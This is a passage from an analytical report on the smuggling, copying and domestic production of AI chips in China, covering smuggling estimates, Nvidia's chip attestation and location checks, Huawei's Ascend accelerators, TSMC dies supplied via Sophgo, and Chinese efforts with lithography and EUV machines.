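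The detection rate matters most and has the least evidence behind it. The analysts based it partly on their estimates of detection rates for tax evasion (about 25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), but chip smuggling may not resemble either. Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the list: Super Micro, with about 141,000 H100 equivalents, and Megaspeed, the Singapore company that House Democrats are asking about, with 111,000. A scheme worth billions of dollars is presumably much easier to notice than a dealer with sixty chips, so applying a single multiplier to both could overstate the total. The total would fall further if journalists are wrong about Megaspeed, which the analysts allowed for by letting its contribution go as low as zero.

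| Median estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | Chips, both years | H100 equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 | 378,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 466,000 | 663,000 |

The medians for the two separate years do not add up exactly to the median for both years combined. The three estimates agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its dealer model from CNAS. Epoch AI's total in H100 equivalents is higher largely because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

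Trade statistics provide evidence that does not depend on indictments or interviews with dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to a September 2026 finding on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because the exporter in Malaysia needs to lie about a banned server and the importer in China does not. At the price per unit of computing power in the Super Micro case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100 equivalents.

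Part of the gap could have an innocent explanation. Customs services usually record imports by where goods were made and exports by where they are going, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore would appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia, but not in Malaysia's figures as an export to China. Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Together with the court cases, the pattern makes a total in the low tens of thousands hard to believe, but the evidence can't distinguish well between 300,000 and a million.

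### Nvidia's position and its checks

Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", and that it does not support or repair restricted products. It said it sells mainly to well-known partners who help it comply with the rules. It also argues that China's armed forces have more than enough domestic chips and no reason to depend on American ones.

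The point about data centres is partly right. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told the magazine that schemes like Hsu's could not supply the clusters of 100,000 or more chips that leading companies want, though they could serve research institutes or military users. But Hsu's order of 7,000 chips was more than three times the number DeepSeek used to train V3, and the Super Micro servers would have held about 80,000 chips. In early 2026 Reuters quoted an unnamed American official who said that DeepSeek may have trained a later model on Blackwell chips.

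Critics of Nvidia's checks mostly question how far down the chain of buyers they go. Erich Grunewald, who studies chip smuggling and co-wrote the CNAS estimate, pointed out that Nvidia could do perfect checks and still fail if a server builder's checks were flawed. He asked whether Lenovo should have looked harder at Hsu. Lenovo answered that Hsu had falsified his identity and paperwork. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, publicly criticised Super Micro's compliance programme, according to 何 (2026), *輝達高階經理與美超微員工涉走私AI伺服器至中國 台灣檢方起訴九人*.

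Nvidia's own inspections have also had mixed results. A $120 million order of 2,400 chips was big enough that Nvidia staff visited the customer's site, but Epoch AI counts the order as smuggled. At Megaspeed, Nvidia found about 86,000 chips, while Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. That inspection at least gave investigators a count they could use. In Taiwan, the Nvidia manager who was supposed to apply the checks is accused of helping to get round them.

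### What a sticker cannot change

A VAX processor from DEC held no record of which customer owned it. If KFKI covered the maker's name, the only way to trace a board was to find a serial number printed or stamped on it. A modern AI chip's serial number is stored in the hardware, where a new label can't change it, and software can read it as soon as the server starts.

Any program can print a serial number, so Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100 also hold a secret key, which Nvidia writes into each chip during manufacture. To check a chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number, and the chip uses its key to sign the number. Nvidia publishes a certificate that lets anyone confirm that the signature came from that chip, without revealing the key. The number is different each time, so replaying an old signature would not work. A dummy server would fail this test however good its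 stickers were, and the signature would identify a board labelled SANDKYAN as Nvidia's.

The test requires powering up the chip, so a customs officer can't run it on a sealed box, and an inspector can't run it on unplugged servers in a warehouse. The identity mainly helps investigators find out who first bought a seized chip. It could also help at audits if auditors insisted on powering up a random sample, which would have quickly exposed the warehouse in the Super Micro case.

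Buyers of smuggled chips also need little help from Nvidia to use them. The driver, the software that lets a computer use the chip, is free to download, and the chip can then work for years without any contact with Nvidia. Refusing to repair smuggled chips does raise buyers' costs, because chips fail and the owner has to buy spares or find an independent workshop.

### Could a chip report where it is?

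Location checks would use the key remotely. A trusted server in, for example, Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to a chip and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 5 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. Beijing is about 4,350 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there takes at least 43 milliseconds. Passing the message through another computer only adds time, so it is hard to make a chip in China appear to be in Malaysia.

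The method is weaker where the legal and illegal locations are close together. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the nearest large mainland city, a difference of 2.5 milliseconds in reply time, and ordinary network delays can be longer. A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip has moved, since the network may be busy. The check can confirm that a chip is where its owner claims, but it can't find a missing one.

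A smuggler can respond by keeping the chips offline. Some honest customers, such as defence laboratories, do that too, so a failure to reply would not by itself prove smuggling. It would still have been a strong signal in the Super Micro case, where thousands of servers supposedly belonging to one commercial buyer would all have failed to reply. Someone could also try to extract a chip's secret key and have a computer in Malaysia reply for a chip in Shenzhen. That would require delicate work on every chip, which would be a serious obstacle with 80,000 chips.

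In August 2025 Nvidia argued publicly against building kill switches or hidden access into chips, because attackers could find and exploit them. A location check doesn't need the power to turn a chip off, so the argument applies to it only partly. But foreign customers may not believe that it only checks location. Days before Nvidia made its argument, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over supposed security risks in the H20, a chip it was selling legally. Compulsory checks could therefore cost American firms some lawful sales, including to countries not involved in smuggling.

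The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks on controlled chips within six months of becoming law. Like the other bills, it will lapse at the end of the present Congress unless both houses pass it first. In December 2025 Nvidia announced software that would let data-centre operators monitor their own chips, including their location, but customers choose whether to install it, and smugglers won't.

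### Who looks for smuggled chips?

BIS wrote the rules and investigates breaches alongside the FBI and the customs service. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 financial year to cover licensing and enforcement for all controlled goods. The Super Micro servers alone cost about 13 times as much. The Wire China reported that BIS had been losing staff steadily since the start of 2025. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had forced out two officials who worked on limiting China's access to technology.

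Investigators seem to depend a good deal on luck to find these cases. Somebody tipped off BIS about the New Jersey warehouse, and Taiwanese investigators found the B300 scheme while pursuing a drugs case, according to 三立新聞網. The SANDKYAN case was also one of the easier ones, because the chips passed through American warehouses where agents could go undercover and seize them. Heim said people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, and asked how many more schemes like this one were running inside the United States.

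Grunewald favours paying informants and suggested that BIS could give them a share of the penalty. Warehouse workers, brokers, auditors and shipping clerks could all notice a scheme on the scale of Super Micro's, and even a small percentage of the penalty would be a lot of money. A bipartisan bill would also strengthen the incentive to report export violations. Heim does not expect any of this to end smuggling, because driving it to zero would cost the government more than it was worth.

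## Can an AI chip be copied and made in China?

If a Chinese factory could copy an Nvidia chip, as the factory in Erfurt copied DEC's MicroVAX processor, it could keep making the chip without a supplier, whereas smugglers have to bring in every consignment. A Chinese team could probably photograph the chip and recover most of its circuits. But no Chinese factory could make it to Nvidia's specification, and adapting it to a Chinese production process would take so much redesign that starting a new design makes more sense. Huawei and its rivals therefore design their own chips. But much of the silicon in Huawei's best chips of 2024 and 2025 came from a factory in Taiwan that was not allowed to supply Huawei.

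### Photographing 80 billion transistors

DEC's MicroVAX 78032 had room for about 125,000 transistors, and its smallest features were 3 microns wide. Nvidia's H200 has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, or die, and the newer B300 has 208 billion on two. The closest wires on these chips are roughly 30 nanometres apart, about a hundredth of the width of DEC's smallest features. Visible light can't resolve wires that close together, so engineers would need electron microscopes, which scan a surface point by point, to see them.

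Scanning the chip would be slow but feasible. If each point covered a square 5 nanometres wide, one layer of an H200 would take about 33 trillion points. A microscope scanning 10 million points a second would need 38 days for that layer. The chip has around twenty layers, so a dozen microscopes could finish in about two months. Samples would be easy to get, given the number of H200s already in Hong Kong.

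Removing the layers is harder because the lowest layers of wiring are only tens of nanometres thick, and the team would have to strip each one evenly across eight square centimetres. The team would probably ruin many chips before it had a complete set of pictures.

Software would then have to turn the pictures into a circuit. This would be easier because an AI accelerator is repetitive. The H200's die has 144 copies of the same processing block, so most of the work would be recovering one of them. Even if those blocks took up the whole die, each would have about 550 million transistors, more than 4,000 times as many as DEC's chip. But the software could compare the copies with one another, and if a connection appeared in 143 blocks but not in the last, its absence would almost certainly be a misreading. Parts that occur only once, such as the circuits that hand out work to the blocks, could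 not be checked this way.

The result would be a list of logic gates and connections without names or explanations. A copyist could still use it, since the engineers in Erfurt could reproduce DEC's microcode without understanding it.

### A layout drawn for TSMC

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, makes Nvidia's chips, and their layout follows TSMC's rules on how close wires can run and what shapes a transistor can have. SMIC, China's leading foundry, has different rules, so a team that recovered a chip's layout could not hand it to SMIC. The team would have to place and wire the billions of gates again, which is much of the work of designing a new chip.

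The copy would also be too big to make as a single die. In an assessment of Huawei's prospects, Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The TSMC process used for the H200 fits roughly 140 million on a similar measure. At SMIC's density, the H200's die would grow from 814 to about 1,000 square millimetres, and the machines that print chips can't make a die larger than about 850. The team would have to leave out some of the processing blocks or split the chip in two. The gap is widening, since Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a TSMC process that fits 224 million transistors per square millimetre.

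Large dies also fail more often. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without one is roughly:

share of good dies = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. Epoch AI gives the example of Huawei's Kirin 9020, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres. If 70 per cent of those dies were good, D would be about 0.26, and at the same defect rate only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good. The 70 per cent is an assumption, because SMIC does not publish its yields. The formula also underestimates yields for accelerators, since a designer can include spare blocks and switch off faulty ones. Nvidia sells the H200 with 12 of its 144 blocks disabled. Larger dies still have lower yields, especially at factories with more defects.

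SMIC is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, according to Tom's Hardware, that a Huawei accelerator takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished product, while comparable work at TSMC takes about three months.

A thief with Nvidia's design files could skip photographing and tracing the chip. The files would contain what pictures can't show, such as the names of the circuits and Nvidia's tests for them. But they would still describe a chip designed to be made in TSMC's factory. In East Germany, stolen information seems to have helped least in the industries that were furthest behind, and a stolen accelerator design would be a strong example of the same problem. The thief would probably learn more from ideas in the design, such as how Nvidia moves data between blocks, than from the layout.

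The last step in manufacturing is to mount the logic dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a slab of silicon that carries thousands of fine wires between them. Getting enough of the memory is a bigger obstacle for Chinese firms than the mounting, because they have assembled and packaged other companies' chips for decades and do it well.

### Huawei's Ascend

The Chinese electronics company Huawei sells its accelerators under the name Ascend. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, and the 2026 flagship, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them to improve yields, because the 950 depends much more heavily on SMIC. By the formula, at the defect rate in the phone example, about 18 per cent of the larger dies would be good and 35 per cent of the smaller ones, so the same amount of silicon would give about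 three times as many good dies.

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR has slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a user, when the chip reads the whole question at once. The 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has faster memory for writing the answer word by word. Epoch AI compares the 950DT with Nvidia's B300:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
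|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations per second | 2,000 trillion | 13,500 trillion |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Approximate price | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Calculations per second, per dollar | 0.10 trillion | 0.34 trillion |
| Memory speed per dollar, gigabytes per second | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The 950DT's price is an assumption, so the last two rows are rough. They still suggest that a Chinese buyer might have reasons besides patriotism to choose an Ascend. How fast a model writes out answers depends mostly on the chip's memory speed, and on that measure the two chips may offer equal value for money.

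The comparison is much worse for Huawei in training models. In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022. The 950 is the newest Chinese chip, and its total processing performance on the scale BIS uses is about 8,000. The H200, which Beijing has been holding back, is about twice as fast on paper.

The 950 is also slower than Huawei's 910C by this measure. Epoch AI's production totals imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 to about 0.5. Much of the 910C's silicon reportedly came from TSMC, so the 950 is a better guide to what Huawei can do with a Chinese foundry. The measure ignores some of the 950's advantages, including support for the low-precision number formats that AI developers now favour.

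Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 GPUs. A December letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025) quotes a report that White House officials found the CloudMatrix performed as well as an Nvidia rack of Blackwell chips, and that this influenced the decision to sell China the H200. The finding is plausible, since on paper 384 Ascend 910Cs do about as much arithmetic as 300 H100s, and 72 Blackwell B200s about as much as 180. But Huawei needed more than five times as many chips, so the result reflects its skill in networking more than the quality of its chips.

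Huawei plans to ship a system of up to 8,192 chips by the end of 2026. At that size, the system can't connect every chip to every other at full speed, so its performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the figures that outsiders would need to judge this.

Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The first of its Ascend chips to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, should be the 970 in late 2028. Huawei's longer-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of logic to fit more transistors into the same area without finer printing. It reports 54 per cent more transistors per square millimetre in a phone chip made this way. Phone chips are smaller and cooler than AI chips, however, and Huawei does not plan to stack an Ascend until 2030.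 Nvidia should be stacking denser dies by 2028.

### How many chips, and who buys them?

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips, which are far faster. In H100 equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even with the highest estimate for Huawei and the lowest for Nvidia, it is only 6 per cent.

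The Chinese market looks very different because Nvidia can't sell its best chips there. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures for the first half of 2026 from the market research firm IDC:

| Company | Share of AI accelerators shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
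| Hygon | 3% |

Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators, 44 per cent fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000. To reach Epoch AI's figure for the year, Huawei would have to supply more than 900,000 in the second half. That is possible, since the 950DT was due only at the end of the year, but it would be a steep increase.

These percentages count every chip equally, whatever its speed. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether it included the banned B200 and B300. Huawei supplied more computing power than Nvidia if Nvidia's 678,000 chips were mostly weak ones designed for the Chinese market, but Nvidia was still far ahead if many were smuggled Blackwells. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's Chinese business had "dropped to zero", which is hard to reconcile with 678,000 chips unless most reached China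 through other sellers or he meant only the most advanced products.

Huawei's claim is stronger than IDC's. Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said in the autumn that Ascends were already outselling Nvidia's chips in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Xu admitted that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, and he may have been describing more recent months than IDC. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) had already put Chinese suppliers above half of the market in July.

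The smaller Chinese chip designers compete with Huawei for the same factories. Cambricon aimed to make 500,000 accelerators in 2026, but IDC's market-share figures imply that it shipped about 100,000 in the first half. Tom's Hardware noted that Cambricon could get more wafers only if SMIC took capacity from other important customers, including Huawei.

SMIC may still have more capacity than these sales suggest. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC's most advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei needed at most 20,000 to make millions of Ascend dies. Those lines also make phone chips, and the estimate depends on yields that SMIC does not publish. But Epoch AI agrees that memory limits Huawei more than logic dies do.

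### The dies that TSMC made for Huawei

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart for clients, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. Since 2020 the United States had barred Huawei from buying chips made with American technology, which TSMC's factories depend on. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, had placed the order, and its TSMC-made die matched the one in Huawei's processor.

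In an August 2026 letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) called Sophgo a front company for Huawei and said it had ordered about $500 million worth of wafers as if they were for its own products. Sophgo denies this. According to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, the company said it had given TSMC evidence that it had "nothing to do with the Huawei investigation". The matching design is strong evidence that the dies reached Huawei, but it does not show what Sophgo's managers knew.

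The Japan Times (2025) reported that TSMC made nearly 3 million dies of this design, and The Decoder, citing SemiAnalysis, reports that Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million. Each 910C needs two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.4 million 910Cs, more than all the Ascends Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025 together. At that quantity, the $500 million comes to about $170 per die. An assembled accelerator sells for many thousands of dollars, so the dies were a small part of the cost, and Huawei had good reason to stock up.

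TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo after TechInsights reported its finding. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending its most advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, and two months later it put Sophgo on the Entity List. TSMC may have to pay $1 billion or more, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). American law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so $500 million in sales could bring a $1 billion penalty. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives. The August 2026 letter still described TSMC's penalty as a possibility.

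This is the closest modern equivalent to Hungary's TPAs with DEC processors. Both had a domestic name but contained important foreign parts that the embargo should have kept out. The 910C that TechInsights later examined also had memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. But DEC had designed the processors in the TPAs, and KFKI could not have made a MicroVAX chip anywhere. Huawei designed the Ascend die itself and used TSMC only to make it, so when TSMC stopped, Huawei could move production to SMIC, though with lower speed and yield.

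The disguise was also different. Sophgo did not need to put a false label on a finished product, because a foundry makes whatever layout its customer sends. TSMC took Sophgo's word for what the chip was and who would use it. In January 2025, BIS responded by requiring foundries to apply the presumption to unapproved designers. It then stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, which contained part of the presumption's legal basis. A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) in July warned that this had opened a loophole. TSMC and the other foundries seem to have kept applying the presumption anyway.

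The November 2026 rule removed the doubt and tightened the presumption. Within days, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) described the effect on makers of chips for phones, televisions and cars. The presumption covers 16 and 14 nanometre processes, which are about ten years old. Many of the chips caught by the pause probably have nothing to do with AI, but their designers now have to prove it. Checking customers more carefully in 2023 might have avoided this burden.

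### Programs written for Nvidia

Eastern engineers cloned the VAX mainly to get its software. Nvidia's customers have a similar reason to stay with its chips, because programmers have written software for them since 2007 using Nvidia's CUDA tools and libraries. An exact copy of an Nvidia chip could run all of that software unchanged. Nobody in China can make one, so Chinese firms have to translate CUDA programs or persuade programmers to use something else.

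Translating a program written for Nvidia's chips is easier than translating a VAX program would have been. Nvidia changes its chips' machine instructions from one generation to the next, so its compiler turns a program into an intermediate code, which the driver converts into instructions for whichever chip is installed. A rival can intercept the intermediate code and convert it for its own chip. If the source code is available, the rival can instead replace Nvidia's commands with its own and recompile the program. KFKI had neither option with DEC's operating system, because it had only the binary version.

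Nvidia's licence terms forbid customers to translate the compiler's output for other makers' chips, though this may not deter a Chinese company much. Nvidia also supplies many of its libraries only in binary form, so a rival has to write its own versions and update them as Nvidia adds functions.

Speed is the more serious limit. A VAX program that ran correctly on a Hungarian machine was a success, even if it was slow. People buy accelerators only for their speed, and programmers tune CUDA code to the sizes of Nvidia's memories and the speed of its connections, so a translated program can be correct and still leave most of an Ascend idle. Software makes a large difference even on Nvidia's own hardware. In SemiAnalysis measurements cited by Epoch AI, changing the software that served a model raised each chip's output from 1,920 to 9,228 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

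Huawei has moved its hardware closer to Nvidia's to make this easier. On older Ascends, programmers had to arrange numbers in long rows and give one instruction for the whole row. CUDA programmers write instructions for a single thread, and the chip runs thousands of threads together, even when some take a different branch from others. The Ascend 950 supports this second approach in hardware, and Huawei made room for it on a smaller die. As with the VAX clones, this imitates an architecture, but only its general method, and the 950 can't run Nvidia's machine code.

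Most AI researchers also no longer write CUDA themselves. They use PyTorch, a free library that sends each operation to whatever chip is available. Huawei has connected PyTorch to CANN, its own equivalent of CUDA, and published much of CANN's code. A lab with ordinary PyTorch programs can therefore move to Ascends without translating them, so it depends much less on Nvidia than East European factories did on DEC. Moving is harder for a lab that trains a very large model, because it has to tune the parts that PyTorch normally hides.

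DeepSeek ran into this when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascends. Huawei sent engineers to help, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips. This was one model on an earlier generation of Ascend, and Huawei's software should improve as more labs report problems. Chinese labs have a strong incentive to help because they can't get as many Nvidia chips as they want. For now they use more domestic chips than before, but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

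## Can the tools and memory needed to make AI chips be obtained or copied?

Huawei was able to move production from TSMC to SMIC because SMIC had the machines, most of which came from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. In 2024 Chinese companies spent $38 billion with the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment, or 39 per cent of those firms' worldwide revenue, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Selling the Forges of the Future*. Most of this trade seems to have been legal. The Soviet Union, by contrast, took about a decade to collect its 2,500 pieces of chipmaking equipment, and got many of them through smugglers.

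### From design file to finished chip

Engineers design a chip with software that turns a description of the circuit into positions for billions of transistors and wires. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, supply most of it. The United States restricts exports of the software for the newest type of transistor. In May 2025 it also stopped most sales of design software to China, then lifted the ban about six weeks later during a trade truce. Software is easier to copy than a machine, as the Bloc's programmers found with IBM's programs. But a stolen copy becomes outdated, because each new manufacturing process needs new files describing what the factory can make.

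At the factory, lithography machines print a pattern on the wafer, etching machines cut it into the layer below, and deposition machines add the next layer. Inspection machines check for faults. The factory repeats this cycle dozens of times. Finished logic dies go to a packaging plant, which mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The last column of the table gives Chinese toolmakers' share of Chinese factories' purchases in 2025, where available. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026).

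| Stage | Leading firms | What the controls cover | Chinese supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens | Software for the newest transistors | Weak for advanced chips |
| Lithography | ASML | EUV and the best older machines; others only for certain factories | 18% |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Machines used only for advanced chips; others only for certain factories | Over 40% |
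| Inspection | KLA | As for etching | 25% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Fast memory sold separately | Starting |
| Packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Little | Strong |

### Fine lines from older machines

The closest spacing that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly:

closest spacing = 0.5 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

How closely a machine can print lines in one exposure depends on the wavelength of its light and its numerical aperture, which measures how wide a cone of light reaches the wafer. Immersion machines, which keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, use 193-nanometre deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and an aperture of 1.35, so their limit is about 71 nanometres. EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and an aperture of 0.33, so their limit is about 20 nanometres. The H200's closest wires are about 30 nanometres apart, so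 an EUV machine can print them in one exposure but an immersion machine can't.

SMIC has only immersion machines and gets round their resolution limit by multipatterning. It can print a layer in several exposures, putting each new set of lines in the gaps left by the last. It can also deposit a thin film on both sides of every printed line and then etch the line away, leaving two walls in its place. Errors add up with both methods. If the second exposure lands 5 nanometres off on wires with 15-nanometre gaps, the gap on one side of each new wire shrinks by a third.

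The method is expensive. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, reports that a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and that a factory without EUV must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. It puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent.

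### Buying ahead of the rules

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached an informal agreement on lithography in January 2023, but the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion models only late that year. Chinese factories used the time to buy more of ASML's immersion systems. By number of machines, their share rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

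The 2024 figure is the most informative, because by then the three best models were no longer available. Chinese orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled that year. The House committee found that the American licence requirement for this machine applied only to certain advanced factories, although the machine can also print 7-nanometre chips. A buyer could order it for a factory making ordinary chips, and officials would have had trouble checking where it ended up or what it printed.

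The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese firms bought about 90 immersion lithography machines in 2024. China relies on 343 of these machines for advanced chipmaking, according to *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* (Chiu, 2026).

Huawei's AI chips need very few immersion lithography machines. If SMIC made every die for the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, it would need about 60,000 wafers. This assumes that a wafer holds about 145 dies of 400 square millimetres and that 35 per cent are good, as the defect rate in Epoch AI's phone-chip example implies. At 120 exposures a wafer, SMIC would need 7.2 million exposures. The American Enterprise Institute puts an immersion machine's ceiling at 2.4 million a year, so six machines running at half speed could do it. SMIC also makes phone chips, and its yields may be worse than this, but even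 several times as many machines would be a small part of the Chinese fleet. A ban on further sales would therefore do little to limit Ascend output for some years, and yields and memory matter more.

### New customers for old ones

BIS controls ordinary tools mostly through the Entity List, so companies not yet on it could generally still buy them. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, which the House committee places in Huawei's network of chip factories, were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. BIS listed them in December 2024, after they had equipped themselves.

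Lam Research's sales appear to be an example of this substitution. Its sales to Chinese companies already under American restrictions fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to the larger group of companies restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, so sales to customers that Washington had not yet listed more than made up for the loss. The committee did not allege that Lam broke any law. Some of these customers may simply have been building factories, though the committee thought they were filling the same role as the companies that had lost access.

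Companies outside the United States had less need to do this. In 2024 the three American toolmakers sold $786 million to companies that were already under American restrictions, while Tokyo Electron sold them $1.23 billion and ASML $2.98 billion. Dutch and Japanese law mostly allowed these sales. BIS also approved many sales. After it put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and BIS granted 110 and refused 22. The approved goods were probably for older chips.

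The American manufacturer Applied Materials received the largest penalty for supplying SMIC. BIS (2026) announced in February that the company would pay about $252 million over ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. Applied Materials shipped partly built machines from Massachusetts to its South Korean subsidiary, which finished them and sent them on to China without a licence. BIS did not name the customer, but Supply Chain Dive identified it as SMIC and its subsidiaries, and counted 56 violations.

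The goods were worth about $126 million, so the penalty was the legal maximum, but it was still less than 1 per cent of Applied's yearly revenue. Richard Müller had to hide his Soviet customers behind dozens of firms, whereas Applied was supplying a customer it had served for years. Someone at the company may have thought or hoped that assembling the machines in Korea put them outside American rules. The settlement came more than three years after the last shipment, and BIS's announcement does not mention SMIC returning anything.

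### The prototype in Shenzhen

China has no stock of imported EUV machines. But Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but had not made a working chip. Reuters did not name its sources.

Former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, built the prototype by reverse engineering ASML's machines. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and found former colleagues working there under aliases. China had been offering foreign-based chip experts signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the final buyer. About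 100 recent graduates took components apart and reassembled them while cameras filmed their desks, and those who succeeded got a bonus.

The engineers in Erfurt worked from photographs of DEC's chip, while the Shenzhen team could ask people who had worked on the original and might know which adjustments had failed and why. Two sources told Reuters that the project would have been nearly impossible without those people.

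The Chinese government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, and chips made with the technology did not go on sale until 2019. China's engineers know that the design can work, but DEC's imitators in Eastern Europe knew that too, and they still took about as long to build their copies as DEC had taken to build the originals.

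There is little evidence from 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that by August the prototype had still not exposed a wafer. In October the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt EUV light source (Li, 2026, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*). The company said that 90 per cent of the parts were Chinese and that it expected to commercialise the light source in three to five years. Specialists interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade, and suggested that it publicises prototypes partly to attract funding and to make the export controls look futile.

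### From light to a production machine

ASML makes EUV light by firing a laser at 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. Almost every material absorbs this light, including glass and air, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light, so about 3 per cent is left after ten reflections. Slightly worse coatings that reflected 65 per cent would roughly halve the light that reaches the wafer. The German firm Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, and Reuters' sources said optics were the main reason the prototype lagged behind.

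The light source also has to be powerful. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. By August 2026 a group in Harbin had reached about 100 watts, and Langdao Silex's 15 watts is a fortieth of ASML's figure. If a wafer spends eight seconds under the light in an ASML machine, it would need more than five minutes with Langdao Silex's source, and a factory has to make several such exposures on every wafer.

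A slow machine could make a few chips for a demonstration or a weapon, but a factory needs one that runs day and night, keeps tin from coating its mirrors, and lines up each layer to within a couple of nanometres. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer who works at SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that the light source would count as meaningful progress only if it was powerful, reliable and clean enough. He thought China could do it and that the only question was when.

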